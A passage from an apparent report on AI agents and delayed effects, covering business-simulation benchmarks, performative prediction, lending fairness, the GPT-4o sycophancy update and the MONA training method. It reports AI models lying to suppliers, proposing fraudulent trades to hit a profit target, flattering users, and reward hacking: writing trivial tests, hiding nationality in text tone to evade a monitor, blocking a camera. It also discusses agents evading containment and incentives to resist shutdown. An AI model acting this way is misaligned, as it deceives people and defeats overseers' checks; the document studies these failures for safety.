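Of the seven models, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted that long. The others failed after 58 to 130 days. GPT-5.5 ended with a net worth of 24,351, less than it started with. A hand-written set of rules reached 131,510, but it used information that the simulator hid from the agents, so the difference overstates how badly the agents played. But Zhang and colleagues report only each model's best run, so typical runs were probably worse.

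Choosing a supplier in this store is a small test of how agents handle delayed effects. The agent sees a supplier's price immediately but learns about quality only later, from returned goods and customer reviews. Across all runs, the agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one 22% of the time. Picking at random among the five suppliers would select the best one 20% of the time, so the agents made almost no use of the later evidence.

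GPT-5.5 checked all the relevant information before 97% of its orders and price changes, but its prices were on average 18% away from the estimated best price, compared with 2% for the hand-written rules. The agents looked at or acted on only between one and eight products a day, while the rules covered 38, and they missed at least a third of the products that were selling fastest or had run out. These failures point mainly to poor policies. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and their results might differ.

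### Staying coherent for a year

Early long runs failed more obviously. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions, and they rarely recovered. These failures to keep track of what had happened showed no clear connection with when a model's context, the text it can read at once, became full, so a lack of memory may not explain them.

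The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It finds suppliers by searching the internet, negotiates with them by e-mail and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries can arrive late and a trusted supplier can go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The strongest models no longer break down during long runs. Andon Labs finds that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and differ from the rest mainly in how cheaply they buy. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from late September, gives the latest scores. GPT-6 Astra ended the year with $15,515 on average, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Grok 4.3, an earlier model in the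 same family as Grok 4.7, had made only $35, so progress can be very fast. But a newer model isn't always better. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, although Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way.

These scores rank the models against each other, so they don't show whether any of them would beat a simple rule. They also count only the money in the account after a year, and some of that money came from lying to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous one had charged those amounts. Such a lie can damage a business relationship, but the damage affects the score only if it costs money before the year ends.

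*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which six agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. The agents negotiate freely, give each other credit and lose stock that gets too old. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The simulation also includes a simple rule that sets a firm's prices from its own costs and recent market prices, clears old stock and uses advance information about a festival to buy extra before it.

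| Roaster run by | Net income over three runs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 ± $3,541 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 ± $773 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 ± $1,424 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 ± $863 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 ± $583 | 28% |
| Simple rule | $3,163 ± $3,475 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 ± $869 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 ± $24 | 18% |
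| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 ± $1,021 | 8% |

The top two models clearly beat the rule. For most of the others the comparison is uncertain, because the rule's income varied by more than its average and each roaster had only three runs. The weaker models sold a fair amount of coffee but earned little on each sale, so their buying and pricing policy was poor. Lost context is a less likely explanation, since every agent could keep a very long history and take notes.

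The two leaders also wrote scripts. GPT-6 Astra used one to issue more than half of its trading commands, for example by accepting every offer above a minimum price. A script makes the same choice in the same situation, which could help an agent with an unstable policy. Astra's income varied by 5% of its average, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but three runs are too few to show that the script made the difference. When Sugiura and colleagues set the models to reason less, neither leader wrote scripts and both earned much less.

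### When one goal or one date takes over

The utility would want its agent to balance goals such as limiting spending, maintaining water pressure and keeping the crews' workload manageable. In experiments from 2025, researchers gave language models simple tasks of this kind, which required keeping several quantities near set targets. The models often did well for many steps, then began to push one quantity ever higher while neglecting the rest, and usually didn't recover. A test that ended during the early successful steps would have missed this failure. The models had understood the task at first and still had plenty of context left, so the likely cause is an unstable policy.

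Agents that share a resource can fail even if each behaves consistently. In a simulated fishery from 2024, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. If every agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons are left and the lake is full again the next month. If every agent takes 12 tons, each gets 2 more tons in the first month with no immediate loss, but the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 80 and then 40, which is too little for every agent to take 12 tons in the third month.

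Most of the models overfished, and even the best one kept the resource alive in only about half of its runs. The researchers traced most failures to a causal error in which the models didn't work out what the group's combined catch would do over time. Letting the agents talk to each other made collapse less common, as did prompting each one to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both experiments with newer ones, so the failure rates may be out of date.

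A fixed end date can also distort decisions, even when an agent understands the consequences well. Sugiura and colleagues ran their coffee market for 30 days and told both roasters that they would lose their position if they missed a profit target of $8,000. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other a kilogram of raw coffee for $12,000. Each would record a profit of almost $12,000 and keep the overpriced coffee on its books at the purchase price, so the loss would appear only after the last day. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they made such a trade in all three runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time.

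When the simulation valued all stock at market prices on the last day, the inflated trades were no longer profitable, and only one of three runs contained one. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, also stopped them. The agent understood the accounting rules and exploited the fact that the score ignored anything after day 30, so the trades did not result from a causal error.

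### Running a closed-loop test

The utility can turn its dated causal map into a simulator and let an agent manage the pumps in it. Every agent should face the same droughts, pump failures and price changes, as in the test by Deb and Krishnan, so that no agent looks better just because it had an easier year. At least one set of runs should keep conditions constant, because any differences between those runs must come from the agent.

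The agent also needs to be compared with a simple rule, and the choice of rule matters. In the pump example, servicing all 200 pumps costs $80,000 and leaves 35 breakdowns, for a total of $220,000. Servicing none costs $280,000. If the utility compared an agent that services every pump only with doing nothing, the agent would seem to save $60,000. But servicing a light-duty pump costs $400 and saves only $200 in breakdowns on average, so the rule "service only the heavy-duty pumps" costs $200,000, which is $20,000 less than the agent's total. These totals leave out the effect of repairs on later services. Human players can also be too easy a comparison, as in the Beer Game, where people usually do badly.

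Three runs are rarely enough. If costs vary by 45% of the average, as they did for GPT-5 mini, the average of three runs has a standard error of 26%, and the average of 30 runs has one of 8%. Rare disasters require even more runs. An agent that causes a disaster in one run out of ten has a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without one (0.9^30). To rule out a rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence, the utility would need about 300 runs without a disaster. That would cost about $37,000 at $124 each, the average price of a full run in the coffee market. A year of Vending-Bench with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, so 300 would cost $243,000. A cheaper model or a shorter task may be the only way to get enough runs.

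The utility should decide beforehand what counts as a disaster, for example 500 homes without water on one day, and then examine the worst runs as closely as the average. It should also keep running the simulator for 13 months after the agent's last decision, using a fixed rule to make decisions, so that if an agent cancels the final year's services to improve its score, the resulting breakdowns count against it.

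To find out why a run went wrong, the tester can save the state of the simulator just before the first bad decision and return to it:

- The tester starts a new conversation and gives the agent an accurate summary of events so far. If the agent now decides well, it had probably lost context.
- The tester asks for the same decision in 20 separate conversations. If the answers differ widely, the policy is unstable.
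- The tester asks what each option would lead to, and when. Wrong forecasts indicate a causal error.

If the forecasts are right and the agent still makes the same bad choice every time, it is giving some consequences the wrong weight. A guardrail can limit the damage.

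## Harms from deployed systems that missed delayed or circular effects

A simulator contains only the effects that its builders thought of, so the utility should also study decisions that went wrong elsewhere. Few of these have well-documented causes. The clearest example, an error in a model of pneumonia risk, was found before any hospital had used the model. The research on lending consists of theory and simulations. OpenAI has described in detail how a ChatGPT update failed in public use, but most of the business cases from 2026 are known only from a few sentences in the press.

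### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project rejected its most accurate models, neural networks. On one set of records, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

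A less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than the general population.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of asthma patients would die if treated at home and 5% would die after intensive care. If they all receive intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5%, compared with 11% for all patients in one of the project's datasets. A model that fits these records perfectly will rate asthma patients as safe to send home, where four times as many would die. Like heavy duty in the pump table, asthma raises the risk and also leads to more care.

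The researchers could have removed asthma from the neural networks' inputs, for example, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For instance, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have rated them as low-risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same false lesson about asthma, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change it.

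Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patient records from the project. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect these patients received earlier or more intensive care.

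A doctor can delete the asthma curve or redraw it, but neither is guaranteed to give the right risk. Deleting it removes asthma from the risk estimate, although doctors think asthma patients are in more danger. Other inputs, such as wheezing, may also still lower these patients' predicted risk. Redrawing the curve requires an estimate of how many asthma patients would die without the extra care, and the records contain few who went without it. An experiment could provide that estimate, but withholding the care would be unethical.

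The explanation rests on medical judgement. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project thought most of the asthma patients had "probably" gone straight into hospital. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. Sending these patients home would be less dangerous if seeking help sooner explains much of the pattern than if intensive care explains all of it.

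Whether the model is wrong also depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model suitable for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care and does not change that care. A hospital changes the care when it uses the model to decide whom to admit.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Retraining on new records would not have solved the hospital's problem, because each model would have fit the latest records perfectly but been wrong about the patients it was used on. Suppose the hospital had used the model and retrained it every year on the previous year's patients. In the first year, the model predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, so the hospital sends them home and 20% die. The next model predicts 20%, so the hospital sends them to intensive care and 5% die. The third model predicts 5% again.

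Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. Write D(M) for the data that result from using model M. The model is at a stable point if no other model M′ would predict those data better:

error of M on D(M) ≤ error of M′ on D(M), for every M′

A model is at a stable point if retraining leaves it unchanged. The hospital's model has no stable point, because a small change in the predicted risk can move every asthma patient from one kind of care to the other. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if small changes in the model have small enough effects on the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and curves upward everywhere, as squared error does. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

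One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers whom its model rates as risky, which makes these borrowers more likely to default. To put numbers on this, suppose that a group's true default rate is

actual = 10% + 0.5 × predicted

The first model learned from loans at the lowest interest rate, so it predicts a 10% default rate. The bank raises interest accordingly, and 15% default. The retrained model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 18.75%, then 19.4%, and approaches 20%. At 20%, the prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it. The bank would see an accurate model, although its own interest rates cause half of the defaults.

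If people react against a prediction, the errors alternate in direction. Perdomo and colleagues mention traffic forecasts, which affect the routes that drivers choose. Suppose a forecast of a 20-minute delay would be accurate, and each extra minute of predicted delay deters enough drivers to shorten the actual delay by half a minute. If each new forecast equals the last actual delay, a forecast of 25 minutes produces a delay of 17.5, and a forecast of 17.5 produces one of 21.25, so the errors shrink. But if each extra predicted minute shortens the delay by 1.2 minutes, the forecasts go from 25 to 14, then to 27.2 and 11.4, and the errors keep growing.

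A stable model is not always the most accurate one, even by its own measure of error. In the loan example, the stable prediction of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. If the bank predicted that nobody would default and charged the lowest rate, 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. The error is smaller, even though the prediction is ten percentage points too low, because the lower rate causes fewer defaults and rare events are easier to predict.

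The most accurate model can also do more harm than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin that becomes more biased as the forecast becomes more confident. Applied to a group of very risky borrowers, their formula might give

actual = 60% + 0.2 × predicted

The stable prediction, 75%, is correct. But the squared error is lowest at a prediction of about 83%, which pushes the actual default rate up to 77%. The inflated prediction makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. A bank that trained its model only to reduce prediction error would therefore have a reason to drive these borrowers into default.

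Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the most accurate ones under conditions similar to those for convergence, though the gap grows as outcomes respond more strongly to predictions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error. Much later work still aims for stability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, lists methods that settle faster by using results from several earlier rounds, and one intended to protect under-represented groups. The bank would only reach its 20% default rate sooner if it used one of the faster methods.

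These are mathematical results and simulations, not records of a real bank. They also leave out delay, because the theory assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use. Defaults can take up to two years to appear in credit records. If the bank waits two years before each retraining, four rounds take about eight years, and the economy will probably also change the default rate in that time. As with the simultaneity bias in the police example, the bank could not tell from its records alone how much of the default rate came from its own reaction.

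### Loans that lower the borrower's credit score

Rules meant to make lending fairer can also have late effects that their authors did not intend. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what a loan does to the borrower's credit score. They assumed that repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. For a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying, the average change is

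0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = 45 − 60 = −15 points

A loan helps the borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even at 80%. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse borrowers whose chance of repayment is between two thirds and 80%, even though a loan would help them on average.

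One common fairness rule requires a bank to lend to the same share of each of two groups. This can make the bank lend more to the group with lower credit scores, which helps that group up to a point and then harms it. Suppose such a group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 a 40% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Loans | Total change in credit scores | Average change across the group |
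|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1,050 | +10.5 |
| 50 | +1,275 | +12.75 |
| 75 | −225 | −2.25 |
| 100 | −1,725 | −17.25 |

Without a rule, the bank would make 20 loans. A rule that required it to lend to half of each group would help this group, but one that led it to lend to three quarters would lower the group's average score. Both rules would look successful at first, because people receive their loans immediately and default later.

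Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal lending rates lowered the average score of black borrowers. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that the same rule did not lower the average. Requiring equal lending rates only among people who would repay did not lower it in either case, and nor did maximising profit without a fairness rule.

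No bank used these rules in the study, and the researchers assumed the sizes of the gains and losses in points. Their model covers one round of lending and assumes that refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. If banks underestimate how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, the fairness rules cause harm less often, so the model may exaggerate the danger. Over several rounds, changes in the wider economy could outweigh the effect of the loans.

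A bank that knew how loans change scores could choose loans for their effect on borrowers and limit how much profit it gave up. In the table, it would make 50 loans. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume this knowledge, and proposes one that learns from measured outcomes instead, such as people's later savings. That method still needs past cases whose delayed effects someone has waited to observe.

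### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a proxy measure that records whether someone liked a reply, but not whether following its advice turned out well. For example, a user who asks whether to resign may be pleased to hear yes but regret resigning months later.

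The tests before release had a similar gap, because none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and most of the automatic tests of its behaviour looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user results. Even a staged release gives little protection if the first stage measures the same short-term approval the model learned to win.

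The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the update combined several changes, including to memory and to how recent the training data were. Each change had looked useful alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

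Testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the main signal favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 10 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance 4 points toward flattery. The honest reply still leads by 6 points after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 2 after all three. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiments that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

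The episode is good evidence that short-term approval can be a misleading signal, but weaker evidence of delayed harm. The flattery was visible in single replies, so a suitable test could have found it before release without tracking what users did with the advice. OpenAI mentions risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health but reports no measurements of either.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would include sycophancy tests in its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds to block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to add a testing phase with volunteers and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what matters than a click, but it takes longer to measure, and some people may stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

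### Four business cases from 2026

The two most relevant business cases come from a CNBC report about small AI errors that build up unnoticed. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* credits the report to Barbara Booth, and Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates it to 1 March 2026. The Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV retells both cases in more detail but does not name the companies.

Starbucks withdrew an AI tool for counting stock, according to Maruccia's *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles* and Fortune (2026). Amazon had a series of outages that Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* links to the use of AI in programming.

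| Company | What the system relied on | What went wrong | Time until correction | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks maker | labels on cans | hundreds of thousands of surplus cans | not reported | not reported |
| Unnamed firm with a refund agent | customer reviews | refunds against company policy | not reported | not reported |
| Starbucks | cameras and laser sensors | missed items on the shelf | nine months | staff count by hand |
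| Amazon | an outdated internal wiki | wrong advice to an engineer | not reported | more reviews by senior engineers |

John Bruggeman, the head of information security at CBTS, told CNBC about the drinks case. The manufacturer had introduced holiday labels that its AI system did not recognise. The system treated them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production.

This could have happened in at least two ways. If the system counted only the cans it recognised, the holiday cans would never have appeared in its stock figures. With a target of 50,000 cans and one production run a day, it would have ordered 50,000 every day, or 350,000 in a week. This is worse than the depot's mistake with seal kits, because the depot noticed the kits when they arrived. Alternatively, the system may have classified the holiday cans as faulty and ordered replacements, which had the same labels and so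 were also classified as faulty.

In both versions, the system's action failed to remove the signal that had triggered it, so the loop continued. But the initial error was in recognition, and a simple ordering program with no AI could have behaved the same way after a faulty scan. The case is therefore poor evidence about how well AI systems reason about causes. It does show the value of a second, independent measurement, such as the number of cans leaving the production line.

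IBM discovered that an AI customer service agent had begun approving refunds that broke company rules after it received good reviews for doing so. According to the published explanation, the agent had started to pursue good reviews instead of following the policy. The reviews arrived soon after each refund, while the losses would have shown up later in the accounts.

That explanation is plausible, and it resembles what happened with GPT-4o, but it assumes that the reviews changed the agent's behaviour. A deployed language model normally learns from reviews only if someone retrains it on them or puts them into the text it reads. Customers may instead have argued well, or the refund policy may have been unclear. The company could have tested this by hiding the reviews from a copy of the agent and giving both versions the same requests. If the copy still approved the improper refunds, seeing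 the reviews was not the cause, although earlier training on reviews could have been.

The Starbucks case is better documented but has a weaker connection to delayed effects. In September 2025 the company began using the tool, made by NomadGo, in all its North American shops. Staff pointed a tablet at the shelves, and the software counted milk, syrups and other supplies. Maruccia describes how it could miss a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting the bottles next to it. Starbucks says instead that it withdrew the tool because it wanted to count all kinds of stock in the same way. Neither explanation shows that wrong counts led to wrong orders, which would be the delayed effect. The company also plans more frequent deliveries, which would make any single miscount matter less.

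It is disputed whether AI caused the outages at Amazon. One outage lasted six hours and stopped customers from paying or opening their accounts. Internal documents originally listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a trend of incidents. Amazon has said publicly that only one incident involved AI, and Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that the real cause was a user error that the company's systems had allowed to spread too far. Wharton quotes Amazon as also saying that the engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated wiki.

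Both parts of Amazon's explanation can be true, since the agent gave bad advice, a person acted on it, and nothing limited the damage. The agent failed to check whether its information was still current. The tests with delayed messages measured the same kind of failure. Amazon's additional reviews would catch such a mistake only if the senior engineer knew that the wiki was out of date.

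## Whether better foresight makes an AI system safer

Better causal foresight prevents harms that come from ignorance, such as loans that lower borrowers' credit scores. It also makes a system with a wrong goal better at reaching that goal.

The pump example can show both effects. Suppose an agent can service a pump, skip the service, or skip it and also pay $100 to mute the pump's alarm. With the alarm muted, breakdowns never reach the log, and each one costs $5,000 instead of $4,000 because crews hear about it late.

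| Option | Cost in the first month | True cost over a year | Cost in the log over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | $400 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Skip | $0 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Skip and mute the alarm | $100 | $1,850 | $100 |

An agent that looks one month ahead skips the service, whether its goal is a low true cost or a low logged cost. An agent that correctly forecasts the whole year services the pump if its goal is a low true cost, which saves the utility $300, but mutes the alarm if its goal is a low logged cost, which loses the utility a further $450. GPT-6 Astra's inflated coffee trades were an example of better foresight serving the wrong goal, because the agent understood the accounts well enough to delay its losses until after the last day.

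Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, argue that a causal model makes it much easier for an agent to cope with a changed environment, and that an agent can achieve many goals more effectively by gaining influence over the world.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

The utility can look for options like muting the alarm before it trains or deploys an agent. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks which variable is the agent's decision and which is its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable if it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. For a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path

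decision → … → X → … → utility

One example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Those opinions therefore lie on a causal path from the system's decision to its reward, and the system may gain by making them more extreme and the clicks more predictable. Rewarding the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions removes that path. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) applies the same rule to a school, where there can be an incentive to influence class attendance and test results but not illness.

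In the pump example, one path runs from the agent's decision through breakdowns and the log to its score, and another runs through the alarm and the log. The utility can break the second path by locking the alarm settings, or by scoring the agent on something that doesn't depend on the alarm, such as the number of homes without water. It should keep the first path, because that path gives the agent its only reason to prevent breakdowns.

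*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a training method for cases where a variable is too delicate for an agent to manipulate. The agent earns reward only for effects that don't pass through that variable. This gives it no reason to manipulate the variable, but also no reason to protect it, so the agent may still change it by accident.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If muting an alarm cost $2,000, the path would still exist but the agent would gain nothing from using it. The method also depends on the person who draws the diagram, who may not think of the alarm.

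### Why many goals favour keeping control

An agent pursuing almost any goal can usually achieve more if it has more money, computing power and influence, and if nobody switches it off. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals because the agent pursues them as a means to something else. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a capable agent will tend to acquire these goals whatever its final goal is.

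The horizon matters a great deal here. Suppose an agent earns one point a day. It could spend ten days gaining control of a larger budget, earning nothing in that time, and then earn 1.2 points a day. Over H days this pays if

1.2 × (H − 10) > H

which means H > 60. An agent with a 30-day horizon will leave the budget alone, while an agent with a one-year horizon will get 426 points instead of 365 by taking control of it. The calculation is the same whatever the points stand for.

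Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, apply this argument to agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people may withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the opportunity. They also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, partly because it could foresee that misbehaving during a test would deprive it of the opportunity. They propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

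The argument is conditional. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists six assumptions behind an earlier version, in which an advanced agent pursuing a long-term goal kills everyone. He treated the assumptions as uncertain, assigning a probability to each, and estimated the probability of such a catastrophe at above 35%.

Recent incidents are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, described agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals that nobody had set. He offers two hypotheses. The first is that training by reward favours instrumental goals, and the second is that training on human text teaches a model to imitate people, who also want to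 survive and stay in control. If imitation is the main cause, shortening the horizon in reward training would help less.

A ban would also need a way to decide which systems it covers. METR's task length wouldn't work, because it doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences are easier to observe than a planning horizon, but even a short one can have effects long afterward, as when an agent cancels 200 services in two minutes.

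### MONA: training on single steps

Developers could also keep the long-term plans but have them come from an overseer instead of the agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in which an agent learns to value later effects only to the extent that an overseer expects them.

The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward only in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such hacks because it passes later rewards back to earlier actions. MONA passes nothing back. Each action is trained on

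immediate reward + overseer's approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

Suppose the utility trains an agent on the costs in the log. Compared with skipping the service, muting the alarm costs $100 in January and keeps $1,400 of breakdown costs out of the log, so ordinary training gives it a reward of +$1,300. Servicing the pump costs $400 and saves $700, so its reward is only +$300. Under MONA, a manager who expects the service to save $700 adds that amount to the reward as approval, so servicing still gets +$300. The manager sees no benefit in muting the alarm and adds nothing, so muting gets −$100. The agent learns to service the pump even if the manager never realises that muting the alarm is a way to cheat.

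Farquhar and colleagues prove the general result with a causal influence diagram. A MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on later states or rewards, as an ordinary agent can. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer, for example by claiming that the alarm is faulty.

The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with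 MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income favorably. For an English teacher with the same figures, it wrote as a caution that very little money was left. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

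A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but this penalty did not cause the model to use the hidden code. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used the code. They suspect that earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third environment is a small grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. When Farquhar and colleagues gradually lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agent eventually began to block the camera.

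These environments are small, two of them with only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make cheating possible. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would matter in a system that runs for months.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, from the safest to the least safe:

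| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be | The overseer may misjudge it |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may reward a hack that the overseer doesn't understand |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
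| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The real outcome | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of usefulness to be the best choice in many cases. In a further loan experiment, they based approval on the decisions of a separate, fixed model that read the summaries. The agent soon learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

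MONA conflicts with methods that help agents learn from late rewards. Reward redistribution and GraphHCA use outcomes to credit early actions, and MONA removes that feedback. An agent trained with reward redistribution or GraphHCA learns more about the late effects of its actions, including the late benefits of cheating.

MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks such as flattery, which can win approval immediately, as it did in the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed the opposite remedy, showing the overseer a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating. That could expose bad advice, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that using outcomes this way can bring back multi-step hacking. They would keep basing approval on foresight and address flattery by other means.

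The method reduces performance. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval leads to the best possible policy, and that approval based on an expert's way of working leads to results at least as good as the expert's. But they don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still mostly detect and correct those systems' hacks.

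Perfect approval is also hard to replace. Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval in the camera environment. The best agent never cheated but did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training could bring back either the good performance or the cheating. Heath also ran most versions only once.

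### A predictor without goals

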